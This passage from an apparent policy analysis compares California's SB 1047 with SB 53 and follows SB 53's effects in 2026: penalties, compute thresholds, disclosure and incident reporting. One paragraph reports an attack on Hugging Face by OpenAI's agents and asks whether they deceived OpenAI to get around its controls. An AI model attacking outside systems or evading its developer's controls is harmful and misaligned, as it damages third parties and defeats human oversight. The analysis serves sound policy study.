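| Harm addressed | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage by some routes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Main duties | Test models, take reasonable care and be able to shut them down | Publish a safety framework, follow it and publish summaries of risk assessments |
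| Ban on release | Yes, if an unreasonable risk remained | None |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the compute threshold | A state agency could do it | The Department of Technology advises and the Legislature decides |

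A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because a large developer can owe a penalty simply for failing to publish a required document or to follow its own framework. Under SB 1047, a court could have fined a developer for breaking its safety duties only if the breach caused harm or created an imminent threat.

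Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also set a numerical threshold for mass casualties. The threshold was 100 people in July and 50 in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not explain either number or the $1 billion figure.

### Objections that SB 53 answers

The newer law omits the duties that opponents attacked most. A developer does not have to decide whether a model poses an unreasonable risk and withhold it if so, or build in a "kill switch". The developer writes its own safety framework, which largely answers the complaint that SB 1047's requirements were unclear. Start-ups also face lighter duties, because a company with a model above the compute threshold but revenue below $500 million mainly has to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents.

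Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only tentative approval, supported SB 53. It contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" and wrote that the new rules would formalise what it and many other developers already did. That is good evidence that the duties are manageable, but also a reason to expect the law to change those companies' practices less than its supporters might hope.

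Opponents had wanted to leave the issue to the federal government. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of state reporting, so developers would not have to report twice if Congress acts.

### Objections that remain

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, despite the working group's doubts about relying on compute. It dropped SB 1047's minimum training cost, so cheaper chips will not exempt a model above the threshold. The law also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning toward the total. But the threshold will still become less meaningful as training methods improve.

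In July, staff quoted the working group's criticism of compute thresholds and responded by adding a revenue test. CalChamber rightly pointed out that the group had advised against general tests of company size, although the group allowed that a revenue test might suit a law meant to protect start-ups. Even without the revenue test, SB 53 would not cover CalChamber's own example, DeepSeek's R1, because the company trained it with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

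SB 53 does even less to address Newsom's worry about "smaller, specialized models." It applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it excludes a genome model no matter how much compute that model used. The July text required the Attorney General to report to the Legislature if less wealthy developers might create a catastrophic risk. By September, the bill had dropped that duty and moved the job of recommending changes to the Department of Technology.

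SB 53's coverage also does not depend on where people use a model, an omission Newsom had objected to in SB 1047. Two of his main complaints about which models SB 1047 covered therefore apply equally to the law he signed.

### How the disclosures are meant to produce evidence

A large developer must describe in its framework how it defines and tests for dangerous capabilities. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Anyone can then compare what the company promised with what it did. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

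These rules could eventually supply part of the analysis that Newsom wanted. If a company uses the same test to measure how much each new model can help with weapons, three or four reports will show whether that ability is increasing. But SB 53 does not prescribe any tests. One developer may ask its model written questions while another runs a trial with volunteers, and nobody could combine the two results into a single trend. A company can also change its tests between models. The state would get more useful data if it required a few standard tests and let developers add others.

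SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. The July version of the bill required them to publish assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Under the final law, they instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The trade associations objected even to this, because hackers might steal the summaries. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers, but Wiener removed contractors from that protection. The law also lacks the safeguards for independent researchers that the working group recommended.

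The incident-reporting rules lost the most value as a source of evidence. In July, any theft of a model's parameters would have counted as a critical safety incident, but by September a theft counted only if it led to death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore not have to report the theft of a dangerous model until somebody was hurt. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition, since too many reports can hide the important ones, but they also praised systems in other industries that record near misses. The theft of a frontier model would be rare and serious enough to report even if nobody was hurt.

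### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and developers' documents are the main public evidence it has produced so far. Anthropic published a framework for complying with the law in December 2025. Developers can also meet the law's requirements with system cards, the safety reports they already publish with new models. This saves them work but makes the law's effect hard to measure, because the largest companies were publishing such reports before they had to.

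From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of incidents each year, and the Attorney General must publish a similar summary of whistleblowers' reports. The Department of Technology must give its first advice on the compute threshold by the same date.

In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said the group had misread the framework. The Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework. But because SB 53 holds companies to the frameworks they publish, it also gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague.

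Companies can also weaken their promises. Anthropic had warned that, without SB 53, developers might "dial back" their safety programmes to compete. In February 2026, with the law in force, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". SB 53 does not forbid such changes, but a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

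The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July exposed a gap in the reporting rules. Nobody was killed or injured, so the attack would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about both points. The July 2025 text also covered a loss of control that damaged property, so it would have given the state a stronger claim to a report.

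In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with the independent checks that SB 53 had left out. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

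The working group had good reasons for recommending outside checks. Bommasani and colleagues argued that independent evaluators can bring more people and wider expertise than a developer can, and have less reason to please the company. They supported this with historical cases and reasoning, but cited no trial showing that audits make AI models safer. Commenters on their draft warned that there were few experienced evaluators and no agreed standards, and Assembly staff had wanted to delay SB 53's audits until 2030 for the same reasons. A register can help a developer find an auditor, but the auditor will still need reliable tests.
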